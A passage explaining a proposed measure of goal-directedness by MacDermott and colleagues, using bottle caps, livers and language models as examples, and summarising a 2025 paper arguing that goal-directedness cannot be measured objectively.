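The highest possible score for one decision is the logarithm of the number of available actions. If a bottle cap can only hold, its score is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, compared with 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. But if someone lists "come loose" as a second action, the cap scores the maximum of 1 bit at every moment, because it always holds, which is the better action. As with the bubbles in boiling water, the result depends on whether the description gives the cap an alternative.

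The measure is easier to apply to the liver. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a distant target only through something nearer, it scores at least as high for the nearer thing as for the distant one. If a liver affects its owner's bank balance only through its owner's health, it must be at least as goal-directed towards health as towards money. This supports the suggestion that the liver is better described as a health optimizer, without requiring a penalty for complicated descriptions. The liver's score for money could still be above zero.

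The choice of target matters as well. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. A low score may only mean that nobody measured what the system was pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence from a particular set of variables, and think that methods that examine a network's internals could eventually have advantages.

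*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with this measure. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. Looking inside a system doesn't avoid the difficulty, the paper argues, because researchers still have to decide what counts as a goal. For example, whether the Sokoban network's preference for short routes belongs to its objective depends on how strictly one reads the word "explicitly".
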